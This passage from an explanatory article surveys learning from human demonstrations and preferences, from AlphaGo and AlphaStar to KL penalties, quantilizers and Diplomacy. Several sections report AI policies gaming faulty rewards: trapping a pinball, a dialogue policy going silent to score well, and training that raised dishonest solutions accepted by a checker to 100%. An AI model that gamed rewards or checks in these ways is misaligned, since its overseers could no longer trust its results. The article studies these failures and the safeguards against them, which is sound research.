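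*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also warns that performance may not fall steadily with added noise in more complex tasks. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) estimates the relation between noise and performance from data instead of assuming it, and reports results 87.5% better than D-REX on average across three robot tasks. A developer can check the assumption of a steady decline with little effort by running the copy at a few noise levels and having someone rank a few of the results.

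### Choosing the clips and using the answers

Clip length affects how long a comparison takes and how much the reward model learns from it. Christiano and colleagues found that people need some time to understand even a short clip, and that for longer clips, judging time grows in proportion to length. They aimed for the shortest clips in this proportional range. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips but less per frame, while single frames would have required many more comparisons.

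*SP3O* (2026) analyses the same trade-off for a fixed amount of viewing. If clips are very short, the judge has to guess how the situation will turn out, as when a casual player compares two noughts-and-crosses boards after a single move. Using longer clips leaves fewer of them, which makes the estimates noisier. The best length depends on the task and on what the judge has to do. Christiano and colleagues' judges could compare robot clips of 15 to 60 steps. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated clips one at a time and could not assess the behaviour from 50 steps, so clips were allowed to run for up to 200.

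People may also judge something other than the total reward in a clip. Suppose a driver loses one point per minute, and two clips each show two minutes of driving, one towards the destination and one away from it. Both totals are −2, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts an even split, but most people would choose the first. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that human choices fit better with regret, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one available, than with total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a developer treats such choices as judgements of total reward.

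One response is to tell judges what to look at. Christiano and colleagues asked theirs to consider only events visible in the clip and to ignore how the player had got into that position, and had them play each Atari game for five minutes first. Another response is to compare whole attempts, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does with simulated judges, but this makes it harder to work out which steps led to the preference.

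Random pairs are a reasonable place to start when choosing which comparisons to ask for. Christiano and colleagues tried to find the pairs whose answers were least certain. They trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and asked about the pairs on which the models disagreed most, but this made results worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random pairs and dropped the method because running several models slowed down the updates. Research on better selection rules continues, for example in *SENIOR* (2025). Taking pairs from the policy's current behaviour matters more than the selection rule, given what happened when the questions stopped.

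Labelers need separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't tell". A tie is evidence that the two clips' total rewards are close, and the loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the predicted totals are equal. Someone who can't follow a clip gives no such evidence. Christiano and colleagues therefore recorded ties as 0.5 and discarded the pairs that people couldn't compare. *SENIOR* instead labels incomparable pairs 0.5, which pulls their predicted totals together. Some ties are useful, but if nearly every pair is a tie, the policy probably isn't doing anything worth comparing yet, and demonstrations would help more than further comparisons.

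When several people judge the same pair, the simplest approach is to take the majority answer. The T-REX experiment with online workers did this with six answers per pair and dropped pairs without a clear winner. But this gives a four-to-two vote the same label as a unanimous one. To keep the difference, $\mu$ can be set to the share of votes. With $\mu$ at 0.67, the loss is lowest when the totals differ by about 0.7, whereas a unanimous vote keeps pushing them apart. Using the share works if people disagree because the pair is close. If they disagree because they want different things, the average may not match anyone's preferences, and the developer has to decide whose judgement the reward should follow.

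Developers often test these choices on simulated judges first, since human answers are slow to collect. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark for this, *B-Pref*, whose judges are irrational in several ways. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses five of its faults: giving more weight to the end of a clip, answering inconsistently, making outright mistakes, skipping uninformative pairs and calling close pairs equal. Reward models trained on answers with all five faults differed substantially from those trained on perfect answers. None of these faults matches the problem in Montezuma's Revenge, where the judges answered carefully but rewarded the wrong thing, so a trial with a few real judges is still necessary.

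## Improving the copy by reinforcement learning

Training a program to play the board game Go needs no reward model, because the rules determine who won. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can search every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo learned to copy strong players, improved by playing against itself, learned to predict the winner from a position, and used what it had learned to guide a search.

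### The copy and the stronger player

The copy learned from about 30 million positions in 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on the KGS Go server. On new positions it predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best network from other research groups.

Small differences in accuracy had a large effect on playing strength. The network AlphaGo used in its matches predicted 55.4% of moves. A smaller network at 54.6% won 36% of games against it, and a larger one at 55.9% won 67%. The 57.0% figure came from averaging a network's answers over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. The averaging took over ten times as long per position, and this version won only 5% of games against the match version inside AlphaGo's timed search.

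The policy trained by reinforcement learning started as an exact duplicate of the imitation policy. In each game, it played against a randomly chosen earlier version of itself, and every 500 rounds the current version joined the pool of opponents. A policy that plays only its latest version can learn tricks that work against no other opponent. Training used the REINFORCE rule, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 before the end of the game. This stage used 1.28 million games and took one day, while the imitation stage had taken three weeks on the same number of processors.

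The resulting policy beat the copy in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, although Pachi simulated 100,000 continuations per move and the policy used no search. The best earlier network trained only by imitation won 11% of its games against Pachi.

The rise from 11% to 85% overstates what RL contributed, because the 11% was an earlier network's win rate. In a separate tournament in the same paper, AlphaGo's own copy beat Pachi in about 55% of games without searching, even though Pachi ran 400,000 simulations per move. Better copying therefore accounts for a large part of the improvement.

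### Predicting the winner

A search also needs an estimate of how good a position is. AlphaGo's value network provides one by predicting which side will win from a given position. When Silver and colleagues trained the network on human games and their results, it memorised the games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones.

Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result. The human games averaged about 184 positions each, so the 30 million positions had only 160,000 results between them. A network can lower its error by memorising who won each game, but this does not help it predict the results of other games. The copy presumably avoided this problem because every position had its own move to predict.

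Keeping one position from each human game would have removed the overlap but left only 160,000 examples, so Silver and colleagues generated over 30 million games by self-play and kept a single position from each. In each game, the copy played the opening up to a random point, the program made one completely random legal move, and the RL policy then played both sides to the end. They added the position after the random move to the training set, along with the game's final result. On this data the error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 on new positions.

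### Why the weaker policy worked better in the search

AlphaGo's search runs many simulated continuations from the current position. At each step of a simulation, it follows the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the move's average result so far, and the other is a bonus

$$u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $P$ is the probability a policy gives the move and $N$ is the number of times the search has already tried it. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program averages the value network's prediction with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game. After the last simulation, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most often.

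Either policy could supply $P$. The RL policy was the stronger player, yet AlphaGo played better with the copy. Silver and colleagues write that this is "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas RL optimises for the single best move. They give no measurement that tests this explanation, but the formula shows how it could work. Suppose the copy gives one move a probability of 60% and another 5%. If the two have equal average results, the second move's bonus is larger after 12 tries of the first. If RL has changed those probabilities to 95% and 0.1%, this takes about 950 tries. When the first move is a mistake, the search with the RL policy may run out of time before trying the second.

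RL still helped the finished program through the value network, which worked better when it was based on the RL policy's games than on the copy's. The tournament ratings show how much each part contributed on a single machine with five seconds per move.

| Version of AlphaGo | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full program | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without quick playouts | 2,177 |
| With a simple pattern-based predictor in place of the copy | 2,077 |
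| The copy alone, with no search | 1,517 |

Replacing the copy lowered AlphaGo's rating more than removing the value network, the only part that depended on reinforcement learning. The ratings don't show that a Go program needs human games, and the later AlphaGo Zero learned without them. Most of AlphaGo's strength came from combining the networks with search. In October 2015, a version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap.

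### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

AlphaGo's RL stage had no term to keep the policy near the copy. It didn't need one, because a policy that wins more games is better at Go. A reward model offers no such assurance, as the frozen ones in the Atari study showed. For language models, developers therefore often charge the policy for moving away from the SFT model. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) gives the usual objective, which for a single prompt is

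$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, $\pi_0$ is the reference policy, and $\beta$ is the price of each unit of divergence. (In the formula for noisily rational people, $\beta$ had a different meaning.)

This problem has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by setting the derivative for each answer to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

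$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The best policy is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose there are three possible answers with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the reference policy almost never gives the third.

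| | Reference | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, reward 0 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Answer B, reward 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Answer C, reward 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Average reward | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | 0.15 | 3.58 |

At $\beta = 0.5$, the factors for the three answers are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so C remains rare. At $\beta = 0.1$, they are 1, 148 and 22,026, and C becomes the usual answer, although the reference gave it only once in a hundred times. These figures describe the ideal optimum, which actual training only approaches. Training can make C more likely only after sampling it.

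Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of beliefs. The reference policy is the prior, the exponential factor is the evidence, and the new policy is the posterior. On this reading, answers with equal rewards keep their old proportions because the evidence doesn't distinguish between them. An answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. Any policy that gave it a positive probability would have an infinite divergence from the reference.

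The penalty therefore stops RL from discovering anything the reference rules out completely. For some safety researchers, that is its main attraction.

### Closeness to people as a safeguard

The safety argument is that a policy that maximises an incomplete reward may do things that nobody thought to forbid. People rarely do those things, so a policy that stays close to human behaviour should rarely do them either.

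Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this precise in her 2016 paper on quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks actions by expected score, then picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. With $q = 0.1$, it samples from the best-scoring tenth of human behaviour.

In the three-answer example, the best tenth is all of C's 0.01 plus 0.09 from B's 0.29. The quantilizer therefore gives C 10% of the time and B 90%. Suppose the reward for C is a mistake, and C actually does damage of 100.

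| Policy | Average reward as measured | Average damage |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.16 | 1 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.1$ | 0.55 | 10 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.92 | 83 |
| Always the highest reward | 1 | 100 |

The quantilizer's damage is ten times that of the reference, and it can never be more. Sampling from the top fraction $q$ can't raise any action's probability by a factor of more than $1/q$. If $D$ is the base distribution, $Q$ the quantilizer and $c(a)$ the damage an action does, with no action doing negative damage, then

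$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

This holds even if no one knows which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better.

A tenfold limit is reassuring only if people seldom do the damage in question. *When to use quantilization*, a post on *LessWrong*, defends this assumption by arguing that teachers may forget to penalise some failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Yet teachers could easily leave these out too. If most of the recorded drivers speed and the reward ignores speeding, the fastest tenth of their journeys will be worse than the average one.

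Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, showed that the guarantee also depends on what the reward omits. It holds if the missing part can only lower an action's true value, or raise it by no more than a fixed amount. If the missing part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee. For example, drivers who stop for pedestrians arrive later, so a quantilizer that ranks journeys by speed would discard the journeys in which they stopped. *When to use quantilization* argues that the missing part can be arbitrarily good or bad in fully general, autonomous tasks, because their actions can have complex effects much later.

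MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. One reason is that increases in probability can multiply over a long task. A program that samples from the best tenth at each of 20 steps can make a trajectory up to $10^{20}$ times as likely. Sampling from the best tenth of whole attempts avoids this. A language model can do something similar by writing ten answers and returning the one with the highest score, which makes no answer more than ten times as likely.

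Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with faulty rewards. Mountain Car rewarded moving right, though the aim was to finish quickly. Hopper rewarded leaning forward, though the aim was to travel without falling. Video Pinball rewarded the game score, which a player can inflate by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary RL exploited the faulty reward in all three, and the quantilizers did better on the true objective.

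The comparison with plain imitation was much less favourable. Only the quantilizer that copied the best 1% of the Hopper recordings clearly beat it. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's quantilizers were networks trained on the best-scoring recordings, so they only approximated the ideal. Selecting the best recordings also leaves less data, since a quarter of the 380 pinball recordings is only 95 games.

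### When the reference is a model of people

A language model's reference policy is a network that has learned to predict human text, but the safety argument treats it as if it were human. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difference can make the penalty ineffective.

Their first point concerns the direction of KL divergence. Imitation limits the human's divergence from the copy, and the penalty limits the new policy's divergence from the copy, but even together they don't limit the new policy's divergence from the human. Suppose the human never takes some action and the copy takes it with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The copy is still an excellent imitation, because the human's divergence from it is 0.001. A new policy that takes the action half the time has a divergence of only 2.8 from the copy, but an infinite divergence from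 the human.

It is also reasonable for a copy trained on limited data to give small probabilities to things that people never do. Such a copy might weigh every possible explanation of human behaviour and favour those that a short computer program can express. One explanation is that people go on as before, and another is that they do so until 2040, then do whatever earns the most reward. Data from before 2040 fit both equally well, so the second gets less weight only because its program is longer. If the extra instructions took 20 bits, it would get about a millionth of the weight of the first.

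RL can exploit that remaining weight. If the copy gives a one-in-a-million probability to a switch to maximising reward in 2040, a policy that makes the switch adds about 14 units of divergence. The switch is strong evidence for the strange explanation, so the copy then begins to predict the new behaviour too, and continuing it adds almost no further divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that, in a situation that has never occurred before, some policy gets nearly the maximum reward at a total divergence that depends on how simple the reward and the situation are to describe. This divergence doesn't depend on how long the policy runs or how safely the people behaved.

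More human data hardly helps. As the data grows, the simplest new situation still to come gets more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The proof is about an ideal learner that no computer can run, and it matters for safety only if nearly maximal reward is dangerous. To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy on top of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model nearly state of the art in 2024. The policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and plain Mixtral wrote the student's. The reward was a score from 0 to 1 that a second program gave each student reply for how positive it sounded.

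The researchers first tried the usual penalty on divergence, but could not tune it. Either the policy learned a strategy that earned so much reward that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so high that the policy never started to learn. They therefore built a network whose total divergence over a conversation could not exceed a fixed limit, which they set at 10 or 20 units.

With a divergence limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The policy used most of the divergence in the first few turns to establish the silence, after which Mixtral predicted more silence. It also learned to use single line spacing, which fitted more turns into the limit of 256 tokens. A divergence limit of 10 allowed only part of this change, but the policy still used nearly all of the divergence to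 move towards silence. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated plain Mixtral the better teacher 85% of the time against the policy with a limit of 10 and 89% of the time against the policy with a limit of 20.

A policy with a divergence of 10 from the copy can always do something that the copy does in only one of 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a remark such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy was further from people than from the copy, as the argument implies. In longer conversations, the share of empty turns was about the same with a divergence limit of 10 and higher with a limit of 20, although the divergence per token had fallen. Developers should therefore monitor the total divergence over an attempt as well as the average per token.

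The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that RL can push a copy into simple behaviour that people would rarely show, with only modest divergence. It doesn't show that high-reward strategies are generally simple, because silence earned a high reward only through a quirk of this reward function. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and call the outcome bad but not catastrophic.

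They propose a more cautious copy, though nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. It keeps every explanation of human behaviour that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. If one explanation gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the cautious copy uses 0.5, 0.3 and 0. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks a person for help. As long as the true explanation is among those it keeps, no action is more likely under the copy than under the human, so limiting a system's divergence from the copy also limits its divergence from the human.

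### Replies, tests and alternatives

Readers who discussed *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on *LessWrong* mostly questioned the aim. One objected that the plan works until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another argued that people can judge results well beyond their own abilities, and might reward a system for curing malaria even if none of its steps resembled anything they would have done. Cohen and colleagues concede part of this, since they expect their remedy to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but to limit anything far beyond it.

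Two tests from 2026 suggest, for different reasons, that the ordinary penalty is a weak defence against reward exploitation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on rewards from another language model, with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. A stronger judge, also a language model, found similar reward exploitation at every weight. This shows that the two judges disagreed, but it is only indirect evidence about what people would think.

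*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied tasks in which a checker accepts some dishonest solutions as well as honest ones. Since both kinds earn the same reward, the exact solution to the penalized objective keeps them in the same proportions as the reference policy. This helps when training without the penalty would increase cheating. In one experiment, such training raised the share of dishonest solutions from 5% to 100%. In another setting, training reduced cheating without the penalty, and raising the penalty weight to 0.3 cancelled the reduction and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%.

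Some researchers try to correct the reward instead of restricting the policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model not to overrate unfamiliar answers. It reports that RL then needs no KL penalty, and that the policy performs well despite diverging far from the reference. If this holds up more widely, a tight penalty rules out some of the best policies along with the harmful ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers the reward model is uncertain about, then chooses the best of several samples. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) is cautious because it believes a very large negative reward is possible, so after a run of consistently high rewards it has more to lose than to gain from a new scheme.

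Some developers have dropped the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the 2025 reports on the GLM-4.5 and Olmo language models as examples.

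## Deciding whether human data is needed at all

Good demonstrations are expensive to collect, and a policy that has to stay close to them may miss better behaviour. A developer can consider leaving them out if random actions sometimes earn a reward, if it's practical to make millions of attempts, and if success doesn't depend on doing things the way people do. Go meets all these conditions. The video games StarCraft II and Minecraft fail the first because random play almost never earns a reward, and the board game Diplomacy fails the last because a player has to fit in with the others.

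### How often random play succeeds

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each step has four options of which one is right, and the reward comes only at the end, if every choice was right. A random policy succeeds with probability $(1/4)^{20}$, or about once in $10^{12}$ attempts. At one attempt per second, the first reward would take about 35,000 years on average. Until then every attempt scores the same, so RL has nothing to reinforce. If a policy trained to imitate human demonstrations is right 80% of the time at each step, it succeeds about once in 87 attempts, so its first reward would take about a minute and a half.

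| Chance of the right action at each step | Attempts per success |
|---|---|
| 25% (random) | 1,100,000,000,000 |
| 40% | 91,000,000 |
| 60% | 27,000 |
| 80% | 87 |
| 95% | 3 |

The copy doesn't have to be good. At 60% it would be useless as a finished system, but a fast simulator can easily run 27,000 attempts, and RL can take over once some attempts succeed. Demonstrators too weak to produce a useful system through imitation alone may still be good enough to start RL.

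Rewarding intermediate steps can also solve the problem. If the policy were rewarded for each correct step and kept what it had learned, it would need about four tries per step, or 80 in all. But someone has to know which steps are correct, and the policy may exploit those rewards, as a policy did in Montezuma's Revenge when judges rewarded apparent exploration.

A developer can run a random policy to see how often it earns any reward. If 10,000 attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. This test can't distinguish a task that needs 100,000 attempts from one that needs a trillion, so for a long task it helps to estimate the probability of success at each step and multiply them.

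### Go without human games

In Go, one side wins however badly both play, so even the first random game produces a reward. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) used this to train AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned only from games against itself. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules, the scoring and the board's symmetries, but no human games.

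A single network looks at a position and outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and a prediction $v$ of the result. A search of 1,600 simulations then uses these outputs to choose a move, and usually chooses much better than the network alone. After the game, training reduces

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a q_a \log p_a$$

where $z$ is the actual result and $q_a$ is based on how often the search tried each move. (The full loss also discourages large network weights.) The second term is the imitation loss with the search in place of the human expert. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network a better expert to copy. The opponent improves at the same rate, so the games stay close enough to learn from.

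The first version trained for 72 hours on 4.9 million games. Played one after another at an hour each, those games would have taken about 560 years, so the method depends on a fast and accurate simulator.

AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games, beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. This shows that a program can reach superhuman strength at Go without human data. It doesn't show how much human games had held AlphaGo Lee back, because the two programs also differed in their networks, search and training methods. When Silver and colleagues trained both network designs on the same games, the newer design was about 1,200 Elo points stronger. A gap that size corresponds to winning about 999 games in 1,000, so the better network alone could account for the 100–0 result.

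A second comparison removes that difference. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the new design to predict human moves and gave it a similar search. This program was stronger than AlphaGo Zero at first, and it remained better at predicting human moves and the results of professional games, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. The comparison shows that RL alone, through self-play, beats imitation alone. It does not show whether imitation is a useful start for RL, because the human-trained program never went on to RL.

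The comparison with AlphaGo Master comes closest to answering that question. AlphaGo Master used the same network design and RL algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it first learned to imitate human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. However, AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board and quick playouts, so it may not have lost because it started from human games. Silver and colleagues suggest that human data can impose a ceiling on performance. If human data limited AlphaGo Master, the ceiling was far above human level, since the program had beaten top professionals 60–0. The match is good evidence that AlphaGo Zero did not need human games, but only weak evidence that training on them hurts performance.

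### Human games throughout training: AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, each side gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the other side's buildings. A game takes thousands of actions, with about $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe AlphaStar, a 2019 DeepMind program that used human games in three ways.

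- As a start: the policy first imitated 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then 16,000 winning games by much stronger players.
- As a condition: during RL, the policy often received a strategy from a human game as an extra input, such as the first 20 units and buildings the player made. It could earn an additional reward for following that strategy.
- As an anchor: a KL penalty discouraged the policy from moving away from the copy.

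The condition and the anchor deal with an exploration problem that the 20-step example leaves out. A policy that has learned to fight with ground units will lose more games when it first builds aircraft, because it can't use them well yet. RL therefore discourages aircraft before the policy has practiced enough to benefit from them. Human strategies keep such options in use while the policy learns.

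Vinyals and colleagues tested the contribution of each use on one map and one match-up, with shorter training.

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no RL | 936 |
| RL starting from the copy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a player that never acts has a rating of 0, and the game's very easy built-in opponent has 418. The version without human data was therefore weaker than an opponent meant for beginners. Starting from the copy helped a great deal, but RL added only 84 points without the penalty that kept the policy close to human play, and more with it. The test shows that AlphaStar needed human data at this amount of training, though a much longer run might have closed some of the gap.

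The full system trained for 44 days and ranked above 99.8% of human players, while the version trained only to imitate people ranked above 84%. The penalty for departing from human play did not limit the full system to the skill of the people it had imitated.

OpenAI used handcrafted rewards instead of human demonstrations to train OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, another complex strategy game. The developers still supplied human knowledge through the reward. Vinyals and colleagues report that the program beat a professional team, although under simplified rules.

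### Learning actions from video: Minecraft

Minecraft players have posted a lot of video online, but the videos don't record which keys they pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, recovered the missing actions in four steps.

1. Contractors played for 1,962 hours while software recorded their screens, keys and mouse movements.
2. A network learned to infer each action from the frames before and after it.
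3. This network labelled about 70,000 hours of online video with the actions it inferred.
4. A second network learned to imitate those actions from the past frames alone.

Inferring an action afterwards is easier than predicting it. If a menu opens in the next frame, the player must have pressed the key that opens it, whereas a policy has to predict that keypress from earlier frames. The labelling network labelled 90.6% of keypresses correctly. In a later test, about 100 hours of contractor play gave nearly the full benefit, and Baker and colleagues estimated that the contractor data needed would cost about $2,000.

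The copy played poorly, making 0.19 crafting tables an hour compared with 5.44 for the contractors. But it could collect wood, which takes about 60 attack actions in a row. A random policy that attacks half the time does this with probability $(1/2)^{60}$, or about once in $10^{18}$ tries.

Baker and colleagues then used RL to train policies to obtain a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a goal that usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes. They rewarded every item along the way, so a policy could get rewards without completing the whole sequence. Even so, a policy that started from random weights never learned to collect wood reliably. A policy that started from the copy learned to make furnaces but never learned to smelt iron in them.

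The best policy was trained with an additional round of imitation, on videos of the early game, before RL. It obtained a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of attempts, compared with 12% for human players with the same goal. It did better than people at earlier items, obtaining an iron pickaxe in over 80% of attempts, compared with 57% for people.

Without a KL penalty, progress stalled after the first few items, which Baker and colleagues attribute to forgetting. The policy had been trained to imitate people using furnaces, but it couldn't benefit from that training until it had learned to get wood, stone and iron. Without the penalty, RL on the early items could erase a skill before the policy could use it.

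These results are strong evidence that starting from human data helped, because the reward and the RL algorithm stayed the same. Better exploration may not be the only reason, since the pretrained network had also learned to interpret the screen. The difficulty of exploration also depends on the controls. Baker and colleagues made the policy use a keyboard and mouse at 20 actions per second. Random play would have had a much better chance with a single command for "collect wood".

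Human data did not remove the need for a simulator either. RL used about 14 billion frames, or roughly 22 years of play at normal speed. For a robot or other system that runs only in real time, a developer would need a much better imitation of human behavior, or a method that learns from far fewer attempts.

### When success depends on human conventions: Diplomacy

In two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that, if the game is balanced, doesn't lose on average to any opponent, human or otherwise. This guarantee doesn't hold when players have to cooperate. Suppose a program learns to drive among copies of itself. The copies could all settle on the left side of the road or all on the right, and either would be safe. Because the reward doesn't favour either side, the program could learn to keep left, and it would then crash in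 France, where people drive on the right.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They reveal their moves at the same time, and one player's unit can support another's attack only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to guess what the others will do from how people normally play.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA with no human data, even though a Diplomacy player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible actions in a turn. DORA found good actions by making small changes to ones that already looked promising, such as giving new orders to a few neighbouring units. In a two-player version of the game, it scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after an adjustment for luck, so the huge number of actions didn't make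 human data necessary.

The seven-player game gave a very different result. If all players are equally good, each scores 14.3% on average. A single DORA scored 11% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program built on human games, while a single SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORAs. Even two separately trained versions of DORA were incompatible. One scored 3% against six copies of the other, which scored 7.5% when the roles were reversed. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play had found several ways to play well together, none of which matched how humans play.

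*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes their next program, Diplodocus, which used the same kind of KL-penalised objective in self-play that developers use for language models. Each player's reward was its expected score, the reference policy imitated human play, and $\lambda$ set the weight of the divergence penalty. If scores run from 0 to 1 and one action is worth 0.01 more than another, the exponential factor favours it by 1.1 to 1 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and by $e^{100}$ to 1 at $\lambda = 0.0001$. A player therefore acts much like a person at the higher setting and almost always takes the best action at the lower one.

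Diplodocus assumes that the other players have a mixture of settings, but uses a low one for its own moves after the opening. It therefore expects the others to act somewhat like people, and looks for the best response with little restriction on its own play. Human data here mainly helps the program predict the other players, whereas the KL penalty in the safety argument is meant to restrict the system's own behaviour.

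Bakhtin and colleagues scored ten programs in games against a mixed group of programs and entered four of them in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each tournament game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. The table gives the results for those four and for DNVI, which did not play in the tournament.

| Program | Use of human data in training | Score among programs | Score among people |
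|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | As a start | 15% | – |
| BRBot | Learns to beat the copy | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty, with a wide range of settings | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty, with higher settings | 28% | 27% |

The tournament scores have standard errors of 3 or 4 percentage points. Diplodocus played clearly better with people than DORA did, but the tournament doesn't show that it was better than the best human players or BRBot. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

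DNVI shows again that starting from human data has limited value on its own. It began with networks trained on human games, but its play drifted from human conventions during self-play, and it finished only 2 points ahead of DORA. If a system has to work with people, a developer should keep measuring how well it predicts human actions throughout RL, because its score against its own copies can rise even as its play drifts.

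### The "era of experience"

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, has argued that AI needs to rely less on human data. In 2025 he and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote the paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), which introduces a talk by Sutton, summarises its theme as a move beyond learning solely from human data, towards systems that learn from their own interactions and observations.

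Silver has since started a company to pursue the idea. In January, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Silver had left to found Ineffable Intelligence. The British government's investment fund Sovereign AI (2026) announced in April that it was backing the company. NVIDIA, which is working with the company on infrastructure, quotes Silver as saying that building systems that know what humans know is "the easier problem of AI" and that researchers have largely solved it.

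*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written by Huang and Lin for Sequoia, one of the company's investors, describes the company's plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." They expect its system to discover all knowledge, including language and science, through its own experience. This goes much further than AlphaStar and every other system that continues from imitation to RL, which already learn from more than human data. So far these are statements of intent from the company's backers and partners, and they don't include results that would test whether a system can learn everything without imitation.

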